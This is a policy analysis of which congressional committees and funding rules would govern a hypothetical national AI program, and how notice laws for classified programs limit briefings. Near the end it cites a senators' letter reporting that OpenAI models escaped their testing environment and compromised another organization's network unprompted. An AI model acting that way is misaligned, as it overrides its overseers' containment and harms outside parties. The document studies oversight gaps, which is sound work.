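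Armed Services also has a claim on the NSA's intelligence work, though the two chambers handle it differently. According to the U.S. Senate's *Establish a Senate Select Committee* (1976), the new Intelligence Committee originally had exclusive jurisdiction over the CIA and primary jurisdiction over all other intelligence, including the Pentagon's. Armed Services could ask for 30 days to consider any Intelligence Committee bill on these shared subjects. The Senate shortened that to 10 session days in 2004, but Armed Services still uses the right.

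The Speaker must send a House Intelligence bill to any standing committee whose subjects it covers, except for provisions that solely concern the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA or the National Intelligence Program. Because the NSA's main budget is in that program, House Intelligence might keep more of an NSA-led AI program to itself than Senate Intelligence could. The chair of House Intelligence can also ask for any other committee's bill if the bill covers intelligence.

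The Senate divides jurisdiction over the NSA's leadership in the same way. Oleszek explains that the Senate sometimes refers a nomination to two committees, as it does for the NSA's director. If the nominee is a serving military officer, Armed Services considers the nomination first, then Intelligence. A nominee for director of national intelligence goes only to Intelligence.

The intelligence committees write an annual intelligence authorization act, which covers the intelligence agencies' programs and spending. Congress has passed this act less reliably than the defense authorization act, and it passed none for fiscal years 2006 through 2009. In recent years Congress has attached the intelligence act to the defense act, so the intelligence committees now rely partly on the Armed Services committees to pass their bill.

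The AI provisions in the annual intelligence authorization act have mostly concerned security. The fiscal 2025 act established an AI Security Center within the NSA. The fiscal 2026 act required the center to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft, including theft from the private companies that build it. House Intelligence members have also introduced a bill to coordinate AI work among the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

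The intelligence committees would be good at asking whether a foreign government could steal the hypothetical program's models. They would have a harder time judging whether the models were dangerous, because that takes different expertise, and most people who have it work outside the government without clearances. Intelligence committee members also hear mainly from the agencies they oversee. Other committees often hear from companies, unions and academic researchers, but few of those witnesses could comment on a secret training run.

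Some members of the House Intelligence Committee bring knowledge from other committees. House rules require it to include at least one member each from Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary. The rules do not reserve a seat for Science or for Energy and Commerce, the two House committees that know the most about civilian research and technology companies. They also limit most members to eight years of service in any 12-year period, so a member who has learned to read a safety evaluation might have to leave soon afterward.

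Other committees would keep some rights under Rule X, which preserves their authority to study an intelligence activity that directly affects their own subjects. House Science could therefore ask how a secret program was affecting Oak Ridge's research. But the same rule gives House Intelligence exclusive oversight of the "sources and methods" of the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Program. Officials could argue that a model used for spying was a method, and refuse to tell any other committee how it worked.

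### The Energy Department

If the Energy Department's civilian side led the program, more authorizing committees would share jurisdiction than if the Pentagon led it. In the House, the Science Committee has jurisdiction over scientific research and "all federally owned or operated nonmilitary energy laboratories." Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over energy policy and the department's general management. Armed Services has jurisdiction over "military applications of nuclear energy," which includes the nuclear weapons laboratories.

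This split largely dates from January 1977, when the House took away the lawmaking powers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had handled both civilian and military nuclear work. Armed Services got jurisdiction over nuclear weapons, the Science Committee got nuclear research, and other committees divided jurisdiction over the civilian industry.

For the hypothetical program, House Science would have the strongest claim on the data center, because Oak Ridge is a civilian laboratory, and on the training team, because its work is research. Energy and Commerce would have a claim on how the Energy Secretary managed the program. Both committees could oversee the safety unit, House Science because the quality of its tests is a research question, and Energy and Commerce because whether the secretary ignored a bad result is a management question. Either chair could plausibly avoid a difficult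 subject by leaving it to the other committee.

The Senate would face the same uncertainty as with Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Energy and Natural Resources would have the better claim to a bill mostly about the national laboratories, which its energy subcommittee covers, while Commerce would have the better claim to one mostly about AI.

The choice of laboratory could matter as much as the choice of department. If the data center moved from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, the House and Senate Armed Services committees would have a strong claim to jurisdiction because they already authorize a large part of the Energy Department's budget. The fiscal 2026 defense act authorized $34.3 billion for the department's national security programs and a small nuclear safety board, according to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions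 of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

Moving the program to a weapons laboratory would also put it in the annual defense authorization act. The department's civilian research has no annual authorization, and Congress last passed a broad law for its Office of Science, which runs Oak Ridge, in 2022. If the safety unit at Oak Ridge needed stronger legal protection, House Science might have to wait years for a suitable bill or ask Armed Services to include the provision in the defense act. The energy and water subcommittees would fund the program in either case, because they fund both the department's civilian research and its nuclear weapons programs, which the Senate Appropriations Committee notes are funded outside the Pentagon's spending bill.

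A real program might include both civilian and military work. The Genesis Mission already covers both cancer research and the design of nuclear weapon components. If one model served both purposes, House Science could oversee the laboratory that trained it while Armed Services oversaw one of its main uses. The law creating the program could prevent some confusion by stating which committees should receive each report, but it could not stop other committees from asking questions.

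These committees care about different things. House Science members generally want the United States to lead in research and the laboratories to have enough money. They have also shown interest in AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the committee advanced a bill on reporting AI incidents and another to create an agency much like the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models. Senate Energy and Natural Resources members, many of whom represent states with large energy industries, focus on AI's demand for electricity and its use of the laboratories.

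The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the broadest interests. In 2023, after a series of subcommittee hearings on AI in different industries, it invited officials from the departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services to a full committee hearing. The briefing paper for *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers data privacy, the electricity grid, robocalls and cybersecurity. It also describes the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data as valuable for AI, and says the department's computing research program had explored AI since the 1960s. More recently, the committee has held hearings on AI's energy needs and on health care.

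Its members would bring useful knowledge of companies and consumers, but a national program would compete for their time with drug prices, broadband and oil pipelines. House Science would find the program harder to overlook, because the hypothetical $20 billion is nearly three times what the department requested for science in fiscal 2027. The program would also bring jobs to Tennessee and contracts to many other states. Under the distributive theory of committees, members who seek a seat on House Science because of a laboratory would want to protect its budget. This could weaken safety oversight, since they might be slower to demand a pause in training than to notice a delay in construction, which they would probably spot quickly.

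### Commerce and its standards institute

A program in the Commerce Department would probably go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already tests private companies' AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over "standards and measurement" and technology research, so it could claim both the training team and the safety unit. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee would keep a claim on Oak Ridge.

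The House would again divide the work. Rule X explicitly gives the Science Committee jurisdiction over NIST. It has done so in some form since 1958, when the House took the institute's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, away from the Commerce Committee. Energy and Commerce could claim the program under its jurisdiction over "interstate and foreign commerce generally." That claim would be strong if the program regulated AI companies or sold its models to them, but weaker if it only built models for the government. The rule gives Energy and Commerce jurisdiction over the general management of the Energy Department, but not of the Commerce Department.

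Other committees would have claims to smaller parts of the program, including the two that oversee export controls. Senate Banking also handles "defense production," as does House Financial Services. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of private customers', and both committees would probably become involved if any lead agency used it to get chips for the data center.

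Senate Commerce and House Science are probably the committees best prepared to understand the safety unit. Both advanced bills to establish the AI Safety Institute, or something like it, in law, and their members and staff have spent several years hearing from people who test models. They would be less familiar with a secured data center holding secrets that foreign spies wanted. They also want American technology companies to succeed, which can conflict with strict testing.

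NIST has little experience running a program like this. It mostly does research and develops voluntary standards. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's briefing paper, for example, describes the institute's AI risk framework as voluntary. The hypothetical program would cost more than ten times NIST's annual budget. Committees used to asking whether NIST had consulted industry would have to learn to ask whether a huge construction project was on schedule and whether its managers could stop a dangerous training run.

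### A new independent agency

An independent agency would need a law, since presidents have been unable to create agencies through reorganization plans since 1984. Congress could use that law to decide on the safety rules, the reports and the Senate-confirmed posts before the agency opened. If an existing department led the program, the president could start it before Congress had decided on any of these.

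The bill creating the agency could go to several committees. House Oversight and Government Reform has jurisdiction over "reorganizations in the executive branch," and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs has similarly worded jurisdiction. Both would have a strong claim if the bill mostly moved existing offices into a new agency. If it mostly created a research program, House Science and Senate Commerce would be more likely to lead, because they have jurisdiction over scientific research and technology policy. A weapons program would bring in the Armed Services committees. The committee that led on the bill would probably keep jurisdiction over the subject afterward.

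NASA is a useful precedent. In March 1958, five months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the House set up a Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration. On July 21 it created a permanent Committee on Science and Astronautics, eight days before President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA. The Senate also created a space committee that year. Congress had not yet settled which committees controlled space policy, so the new ones took less jurisdiction from existing committees than an AI committee would today. The House committee is now the Science Committee, and House Rule X still lists NASA by name in its jurisdiction.

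If Congress created an AI agency without changing committee jurisdictions, it would probably treat the program much like NASA or the National Science Foundation, as another independent agency under House Science. The agency's leaders would appear before committees friendly to research, which would suit a largely open scientific program better than a secret one. Members who wanted stronger control over the data center's security would have to involve Armed Services or Intelligence, restoring some of the division that a single agency was supposed to avoid.

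House Oversight would be a backstop. It can investigate any matter, even one under another committee's jurisdiction, and must make its findings available to that committee. Its members are used to looking for waste and misconduct, and are often more interested in doing so when the president belongs to the other party. They might not look into a slow decline in the quality of safety testing until something went wrong.

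Federal law also requires executive agencies to give information to House Oversight, or to any seven of its members, on request. The minority could use this law to demand records until 2023, when the House began requiring that the chair be one of the seven. The House adopts its rules every two years, so it could drop that condition in January 2027.

### A White House office

House Oversight would have the clearest claim on a program that the White House ran directly. Rule X gives it oversight of "Government activities at all levels, including the Executive Office of the President." The House added the reference to the president's office in 2019 to remove any doubt that it was covered. In the Senate, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee studies the efficiency and effectiveness of all agencies. The Future of Life Institute reports that the committee's chair can now issue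 subpoenas without the ranking member's consent.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is a partial exception. House Science and Senate Commerce oversee it, and the Senate confirms its director, currently Michael Kratsios. A program under Kratsios would have a leader who regularly testifies, unlike a program under the White House chief of staff or another close adviser.

Presidents of both parties have argued that Congress cannot compel their closest advisers to testify. Federal trial judges rejected this claim in 2008 and again in Donald McGahn's case in 2019, but no appeals court has settled the question.

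If a White House office led the AI program, its director might not testify before Congress, as happened with Tom Ridge. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush put Ridge in charge of a new White House Office of Homeland Security. In 2002 the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee asked him to testify about a homeland security budget of nearly $38 billion. The White House refused, saying that Ridge was a presidential adviser, and offered informal briefings instead. The dispute became one of the arguments for a department with a Senate-confirmed secretary. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November, and Ridge became its first secretary.

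A White House office would also struggle to run a data center itself, so in the imaginary case the White House would probably direct the program while the Energy Department built the data center and signed the contracts. House Science could then call the Energy Secretary, who might truthfully say that someone else had made the important decisions. House Oversight could ask that person to testify, but might get only a briefing. Committees would find the safety unit especially hard to monitor if it reported to the adviser responsible for meeting the program's deadlines.

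The committees' interests would not help much either. House Oversight and its Senate counterpart have expertise in federal contracts, personnel and records, and would probably notice a conflict of interest or an improper purchase, but they have less experience with scientific research. House Science and Senate Commerce have more, but an adviser outside the science office could tell them that their questions belonged elsewhere.

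### A domestic task force led by the intelligence director

The Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, combines features of an intelligence agency and a White House office, but its work concerns the whole economy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

The intelligence committees have the strongest claim to jurisdiction over Clayton. The House rule explicitly covers the director, so a bill giving the director permanent duties on AI would probably go to House Intelligence, along with other committees. Senate Intelligence would have a similar claim. Both committees could ask whether the Force was using intelligence staff and money for domestic policy, which is sensitive because the law limits what American spy agencies can do at home.

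They have a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over the Force's recommendations. House Education and Workforce and Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions handle AI's effect on wages. The two Judiciary committees handle market power among AI companies, and House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce handle consumer protection. A bill to carry out the Force's advice on any of these subjects would go to the committees that handle that subject, regardless of who had chaired the Force.

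The other members of the Force also answer to different committees in their regular jobs. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission answers mainly to Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answers to Armed Services, and the head of the federal personnel office answers to House Oversight and its Senate counterpart. Each committee could call the member it knows best and ask about the Force, but it would hear about only part of the group's work. Of the members, only Clayton could speak for the whole Force.

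Clayton could exploit the confusion to delay his testimony. If the intelligence committees asked about jobs or competition, he could say that the subject was outside their jurisdiction. If the Commerce committees invited him, he could say that the director of national intelligence answers to the intelligence committees, or that his work on the Force was confidential advice to the president. None of these answers would defeat a subpoena by itself.

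House Oversight is in the best position to avoid this, because its authority covers the president's office and it can investigate any subject. It could question Clayton about both jobs at once. For a national AI program that grew out of the Force, it could also compare the Energy Department's account with the White House's. But most of the laws its findings might call for would still have to go through Intelligence, Armed Services, Science, or Energy and Commerce, depending on where the program ended up.

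## What power would the Appropriations committees have?

The Appropriations committees write most of the funding limits that could stop part of a national AI program. But each subcommittee controls only the money in its own bill, and a program can often get money from other sources.

### How money reaches a program

President Trump sent Congress the budget request for fiscal 2027 on April 3, 2026, about six months before the fiscal year starts on October 1. Congress is then supposed to agree on a total for annual spending and assign it to the Appropriations committees. The House committee divides its total among its 12 subcommittees, according to *Appropriations Committee Approval of Top-Line Numbers for Bills*, from Rep. Simpson's office. A subcommittee that wants to pay for something new has to fit it within its share, usually by cutting something else.

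Congress often works without an agreed spending total. CRFB, a budget watchdog group, notes that each chamber can set its own total when there is no budget resolution, and that no enforceable caps applied to fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that Congress still had not settled the fiscal 2027 allocations in late June. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its energy and water bill two months earlier.

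Each appropriations bill comes with a committee report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language*, these reports usually contain directives to agencies, such as what to include in next year's budget request and when to notify the committees. A bill can make parts of its report binding. For example, the House energy and water bill for fiscal 2027, which is still before Congress, would require the Energy Department to spend its money in the amounts listed in a table in the report.

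Most requests in a committee report are not legally binding. AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, found that the committee supports the Genesis Mission in its report on this bill but asks for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs.

The amounts and directives for secret programs go into a classified annex that accompanies the defense spending bill. The public bill shows only the large accounts that contain the secret money. The Defense subcommittee could therefore require safety tests for a secret training run without most of Congress knowing about the run. This arrangement is still more formal than the secret funding of the Manhattan Project. The energy and water bill also contains some secret money, in a $1.17 billion account that partly covers "classified activities."

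Congress rarely finishes its spending bills on time. It started fiscal 2027 with a stopgap law lasting until December 11, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its defense bill until November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. A December proposal, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027.

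Stopgap laws usually continue existing programs at about the previous year's level and forbid new ones. A new AI program or a new office to test its models would have to wait for a full-year bill or get a special exception.

### Three subcommittees and no total

The hypothetical $20 billion program could be split among three agencies, with the Energy Department building the data center, the Pentagon training the models, and NIST testing them. A different Appropriations subcommittee would then fund each part.

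| Part of the program | Subcommittee | Size of its fiscal 2027 bill | Program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, $15 billion | Energy and Water Development | $62.5 billion (House) | 24% |
| Training team, $4 billion | Defense | $1.07 trillion (Senate) | 0.4% |
| Safety unit, $1 billion | Commerce, Justice, Science | $81.1 billion (Senate) | 1.2% |

The Energy and Water subcommittee would almost certainly notice a project that took up a quarter of its bill, but the Defense subcommittee could easily overlook the training team. The safety unit would have the hardest time getting money because it would compete with the other programs in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers NASA, the National Science Foundation and the whole Justice Department,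 and warns that the 2030 census will need substantial extra money in the next few years.

NIST's own budget would do little to fund the $1 billion safety unit. *Public Law 119–74* (2026) gave the institute's main research account about $1.25 billion for fiscal 2026, but about $405 million of that was for local projects requested by individual members of Congress. The remaining $845 million or so is less than the unit would cost.

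No subcommittee could move money from the data center to testing if tests showed that the models were becoming dangerous, because the data center and NIST are funded in different bills. The leaders of the full committees could move money between subcommittees, and a few of their staff would probably know the program's total budget. But no subcommittee would be responsible for judging whether $1 billion of testing was enough for $19 billion of development. If the training team's budget were in the classified annex, the members funding the safety unit might not know what the unit was supposed to test.

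Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the White House to submit one budget table for the whole program, with a classified version if necessary. The subcommittees would still write separate bills, but each would know what the others were paying for.

### What appropriators can forbid, delay or keep alive

House rules generally bar spending bills from changing permanent law, but they allow a bill to prohibit spending its money on particular things. Appropriators therefore write many of their policies as limits on spending. The House energy and water bill, for example, would leave a 2024 clean-energy standard for federal buildings legally in force but bar the Energy Department from using the bill's money to carry it out.

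The same bill has a condition that Congress could copy for AI training runs. It would forbid spending on the construction of high-hazard nuclear facilities unless the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments independently checks that the project meets nuclear safety rules. That office is independent of the construction project but part of the Energy Department, so Congress would have to decide whether an AI program needed outside testers.

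Appropriators can also withhold money until an agency produces a required document. For construction projects costing more than $100 million, the House bill would bar the Energy Department from approving a project's baseline budget or the start of construction without a separate, independent cost estimate. This requirement would probably apply if the department built the $15 billion data center itself. On a smaller scale, the fiscal 2026 law requires NIST to send the Appropriations committees a spending plan before using up to about $2.6 million to administer certain construction projects.

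The department could not legally go ahead without a cost estimate, but the bill doesn't require the estimate to be favorable. Congress could make the same mistake with AI by requiring only that a safety report exist. It could write a stronger condition by specifying which results would stop the work and who would judge them.

Appropriators can also keep funding a program after its authorization has lapsed. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, authorized specific sums for an Energy Department AI research program only through fiscal 2025. According to the House Appropriations Committee, the fiscal 2026 spending law maintained support for the department's AI work. This was not unusual, because the department has other legal authority for research. House and Senate rules require committee reports to list appropriations that lack authorization,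 but the House routinely waives its rule against such appropriations.

The National Security Act sets a stricter rule for intelligence spending, requiring Congress to authorize it specifically. The House energy and water bill would treat fiscal 2027 intelligence funds as authorized until Congress passes that year's intelligence authorization act. This would avoid a shutdown of spy agencies if the act is late, and it would also keep the intelligence committees from stopping an AI program simply by refusing to pass their bill.

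Appropriators share some of these tools with the Armed Services committees, which can put similar limits in the annual defense policy bill.

A funding limit also normally lasts one year and covers only the money in its own bill. If the Energy and Water subcommittee barred funding for a training run, the Pentagon could still pay for it unless the Defense subcommittee adopted the same limit or the original limit covered money from "this or any other Act."

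Appropriators can stop work more easily than they can make an administration do it. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of it. Most research money for the Energy Department and NIST does not expire, so the same maneuver would not cancel a safety unit's budget. But an administration that disliked the unit could spend the money slowly, which Congress would find harder to detect than a purchase it had prohibited.

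### Money outside the yearly bills

A funding condition works best when a program needs the appropriators' money every year. Several other sources of money would make a national AI program less dependent on the appropriators.

The largest exception to the Appropriations committees' control of spending is probably reconciliation, the party-line budget procedure that the Pentagon hoped to use for its AI Arsenal. Authorizing committees write most of the spending in a reconciliation law. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $3.885 billion, available through fiscal 2029, including $115 million for AI. It gave the Energy Department another $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI models and start a shared computing platform called the American Science Cloud.

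Unlike an annual appropriation, that money does not come up for renewal each year. If the nuclear agency ignored a question about its AI work in 2027, the appropriators could not withhold the $115 million, because the agency would already have it. They could cut its regular budget or try to pass a law taking the money back. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's Defense subcommittee, made a related complaint in November 2026, saying that deterring America's adversaries was "bigger than one-time surges of cash."

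A party that held the White House and both chambers could use the same procedure to fund several years of a national AI program in one vote.

Leftover money from older laws is another source of funding. The administration sought $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, but the appropriators kept control of that money. The Congressional Research Service found that the House Appropriations Committee's report neither funded the office nor mentioned it. The House bill would instead move $2.675 billion of the law's unspent funds to nuclear reactor projects. It would also give the Energy Department's existing scientific computing program $70 million more than the administration requested. The House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over this research, could only note in its briefing paper that the office had received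 nothing.

### Moving money after Congress has approved it

Reprogramming means moving money from one purpose to another within an account. The House energy and water bill would require 30 days' notice and the Appropriations committees' approval for any change to a program of more than $5 million or 10%, whichever is less. Five million dollars is half a percent of the hypothetical safety unit's budget, so if the unit were in the Energy Department, managers there would need the committees' approval to cut it by more than that to buy more chips. The bill would also forbid using reprogramming to start a program.

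The energy secretary could waive these rules if following them would pose a substantial risk to national security, and would have to tell the appropriators no later than three days after acting. An official who believed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI could easily argue that such a risk existed.

The committees' right to approve reprogramming is also legally doubtful. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot give one of its chambers a veto over executive decisions, and presidents have since treated requirements for committee approval as requirements for notice. Agencies usually ask permission anyway, because the committees write their next budget. In 2019, however, the Pentagon moved $1 billion toward a border wall after House committees refused to approve the transfer. A president who cared as much about an AI program might do the same.

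An agency can also start a lot of new work without reprogramming if the work fits an existing program. In December 2025, about six weeks before the full-year spending law passed, the Energy Department announced $320 million for the American Science Cloud and a group of AI model projects. "We are already executing," Dario Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, told the House Science Committee, according to FedScoop. Appropriators had funded scientific computing before, and the department could describe much of Genesis as a continuation of that work.

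### Government stakes and private money

In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had funded in 2022 to help companies build chip factories. Congress did not vote on whether the government should become a shareholder.

If the government took a similar stake in an AI developer, it could influence research that the company mostly paid for itself. The Appropriations committees could refuse to fund further share purchases, but they could not attach yearly conditions to spending from the company's own revenue. They would have even less control if the company became profitable and no longer needed federal help.

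Private partners can reduce a program's need for federal money without selling the government any shares. The University of Washington describes the Genesis Mission Consortium as a public-private partnership to apply AI to scientific discovery. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers that private companies would finance. If a company built the hypothetical data center there, Congress might not have to appropriate any of the $15 billion.

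The appropriators would keep some control, because the department would still need money for its staff and for any computing time it bought. Agencies also generally cannot add private money to their budgets without permission from Congress. But if a company owned the machines and trained the models itself, with federal scientists as advisers, it could keep training after a ban on federal spending, though it would lose the advisers.

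### A yearly budget and a technology that doubles every few months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, estimates that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

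A 12-month budget therefore spans about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase. The full cycle, from the April 2026 request to the end of fiscal 2027, lasts about 18 months, enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. If the rate held, AI systems could go from handling one-day tasks when the president sent the request to handling tasks of about a month by the end of the fiscal year.

This is a serious problem for any funding condition that names a particular model or a fixed test. Members might write a condition to address the dangers of one generation of models, but it could take effect when the program was training another. A stopgap from October to mid-March would by itself cover about one and a half doublings, while appropriators mostly continued the previous year's decisions.

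A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not mean that AI becomes ten times as dangerous or that a program needs ten times as much money. The measure is also less informative about work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A safety unit would still need people to design evaluations even as models became much better at programming.

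Some parts of an AI program also change slowly enough for Congress to oversee through a yearly budget. A data center takes longer to plan and build than a model takes to train, so Congress can review its cost, location and security every year. Decisions about individual models are harder to fit into that schedule.

Appropriators can tie spending conditions to events. For example, a bill could require the program to send test results to the committees before every training run above a certain size, and forbid spending on the run for the next 30 days. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow by about a fifth during that wait. The committees could object, but under the *Chadha* ruling their objection could not legally extend the ban. Congress would have to write the grounds for a longer ban into the original bill, or pass another law within the 30 days.

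## Who in Congress would be told about a classified program?

A rule that sends test results to Congress before each training run works only if someone there can receive them. If a national AI program were classified, who could receive them would depend on which agency ran the program and how it labeled the work. In one case, the law would require officials to explain the program to only four of the 535 members who could vote on its funding.

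Members of Congress get access to secrets through their office and don't need security clearances, but congressional staff do. In practice, agencies share secrets only with members who need them for their committee work, and the executive branch has a lot of influence over which members those are. No special notice law would apply to a program outside the intelligence agencies with an ordinary Secret or Top Secret label, so committees would have to learn about it through budget documents, hearings and their own questions. Congress has written separate notice laws for intelligence work and for programs with extra secrecy.

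### The notice laws

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of all intelligence activities. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts a similar duty on the director of national intelligence and the head of every agency involved. They must report significant activities in advance, report significant failures in writing, and hand over documents that either committee requests. These duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Under the act, the president doesn't need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

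The director also sets the standards for written reports on failures. If an NSA model passed its safety tests and then behaved dangerously, Jay Clayton's office would strongly influence whether that counted as an intelligence failure.

Intelligence agencies put their most sensitive work in controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify the intelligence committees, the Appropriations committees and the four party leaders before it creates one. The director must then brief them at least twice a year, or whenever one of them asks. The agency must usually give notice before moving a capability out of such a program, which would probably include giving a trained model to the Pentagon. The section does not require notice to the Armed Services committees, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

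At the Pentagon, a special access program is a classified program with tighter access rules than its classification level alone requires. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the "defense committees" at least 30 days before starting one. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in both chambers and the two Defense subcommittees. The Code also calls for annual reports on each program's costs and milestones, but a note in the Code lists these among the reports that a 2016 law ended after 2021.

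The secretary of defense can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. Programs handled this way are known as waived programs. Under the wording of the law, at most 12 members would get the details. Pentagon policy has normally limited access to the leaders of the four full committees and, by agreement, their staff directors.

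A parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, covers the nuclear weapons agency. It names the same committees and allows the same kind of waiver, but it also lets the agency's administrator waive the advance notice and the 30-day wait. A secret AI program under that agency could therefore start before the full committees knew about it. The administrator would have to give the committees' leaders the information and the reasons for the waiver, but the law sets no deadline.

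Another section of the U.S. Code covers special access programs in most other departments, apparently including the civilian side of the Energy Department. These departments must notify congressional leaders, the authorizing and Appropriations committees with jurisdiction, House Oversight, and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. If a department leaves sensitive details out of a report, it must still give them to the same group. House Science would therefore be told about a secret program at Oak Ridge, but it would lose that right if the program moved to the nuclear weapons agency. Under the current executive order on classification, the Commerce Department would need the president's authorization to create a special access program.

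Congress added the newest and narrowest of these laws, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, to the U.S. Code in 2022. It covers secret programs that the other laws miss, including those set up at the president's direction. Officials must notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days, and brief them before spending any money, but they do not have to tell any committee. A secret AI program in a White House office would probably fall under this law, so even House Oversight would have no right to be notified.

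The table applies these laws to a future AI program. The last two rows depend on how officials read the definitions.

| Type of secret program | Normal audience | Smallest audience for the details | Can it start before Congress has notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access program in an intelligence agency | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, four party leaders | The same | No |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Gang of Eight | Sometimes |
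| Pentagon special access program | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Their chairs and ranking members | No, and it must wait 30 days |
| Special access program in the nuclear weapons agency | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Their chairs and ranking members | Yes, with a waiver |
| Special access program on the Energy Department's civilian side | Committees with jurisdiction, both government-wide oversight committees, congressional leaders | The same | No, and it must wait 30 days |
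| White House program | Four party leaders | The same | No, and it must wait 30 days |

The laws on special access programs require the Pentagon to report descriptions, milestones, costs and changes in classification, but not accidents. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators described how OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment a month earlier and compromised another organization's network, without any instruction to do so. If that happened in a Pentagon special access program, the Pentagon could comply with the notice law without telling the committees about it. The intelligence laws do require reports of failures, including failures of covert actions, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes.

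### Why building AI is not a covert action

The best-known rule for restricted briefings applies only to covert actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces it to a 1980 law that let presidents limit advance notice of especially sensitive operations to eight members of Congress. These members, known as the Gang of Eight, are the four party leaders in the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

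The current version is in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Before a covert action, the president must approve a "finding" that explains why it is necessary, and normally sends it to both intelligence committees. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can send it only to the Gang of Eight, with written reasons. The committees' other members must still be told that the finding exists and be given a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either show it to all of them or give the Gang of Eight new reasons for waiting. The law doesn't limit how many times the president can extend the delay. It also provides for cases without advance notice, in which the president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

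A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Training a model in Tennessee does not do this by itself. Most secret weapons are meant to change the military balance, and the government has not treated their development as covert action. The Air Force developed the F-117 stealth fighter as a secret military program, for example. By that practice, a secret AI program would not be a covert action just because it was meant to change the military balance with China. The definition also excludes traditional military activities and work whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

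Using the finished model could be a covert action. If the CIA used it to run fake political movements abroad or secretly sabotage a foreign AI laboratory, the president would need a finding. A military cyberattack would usually fall under a different law, which treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The Pentagon must report sensitive operations to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees within 48 hours.

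A president therefore could not rely on the Gang of Eight rule to avoid telling the full committees that an AI system was being built. But presidents have limited briefings to the Gang of Eight without clear legal permission, as happened with the surveillance program of the early 2000s.

### What a briefed member can do

In a typical Gang of Eight briefing, officials describe the program aloud in a secure room. Members usually can't bring staff, keep notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they heard with colleagues on their own committee. These limits come from practice, not from the covert action law, and members mostly accept them because the White House controls the information and could share less.

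Secrecy makes it hard for members to act on a concern. A member who thinks a program is dangerous can vote against the bill that funds it, but can't tell other members why they should do the same or ask an engineer whether the officials' explanation makes sense. Members also may not know the subject of a briefing until it starts, so they may have no time to work out the right questions.

Members can still object in private, which sometimes works. In 2004, *Time* magazine reported that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, had protested strongly to the White House about a secret plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and that the administration had scaled the plan back. In February 2003, Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, wrote to the CIA urging it not to destroy videotapes of its interrogations, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

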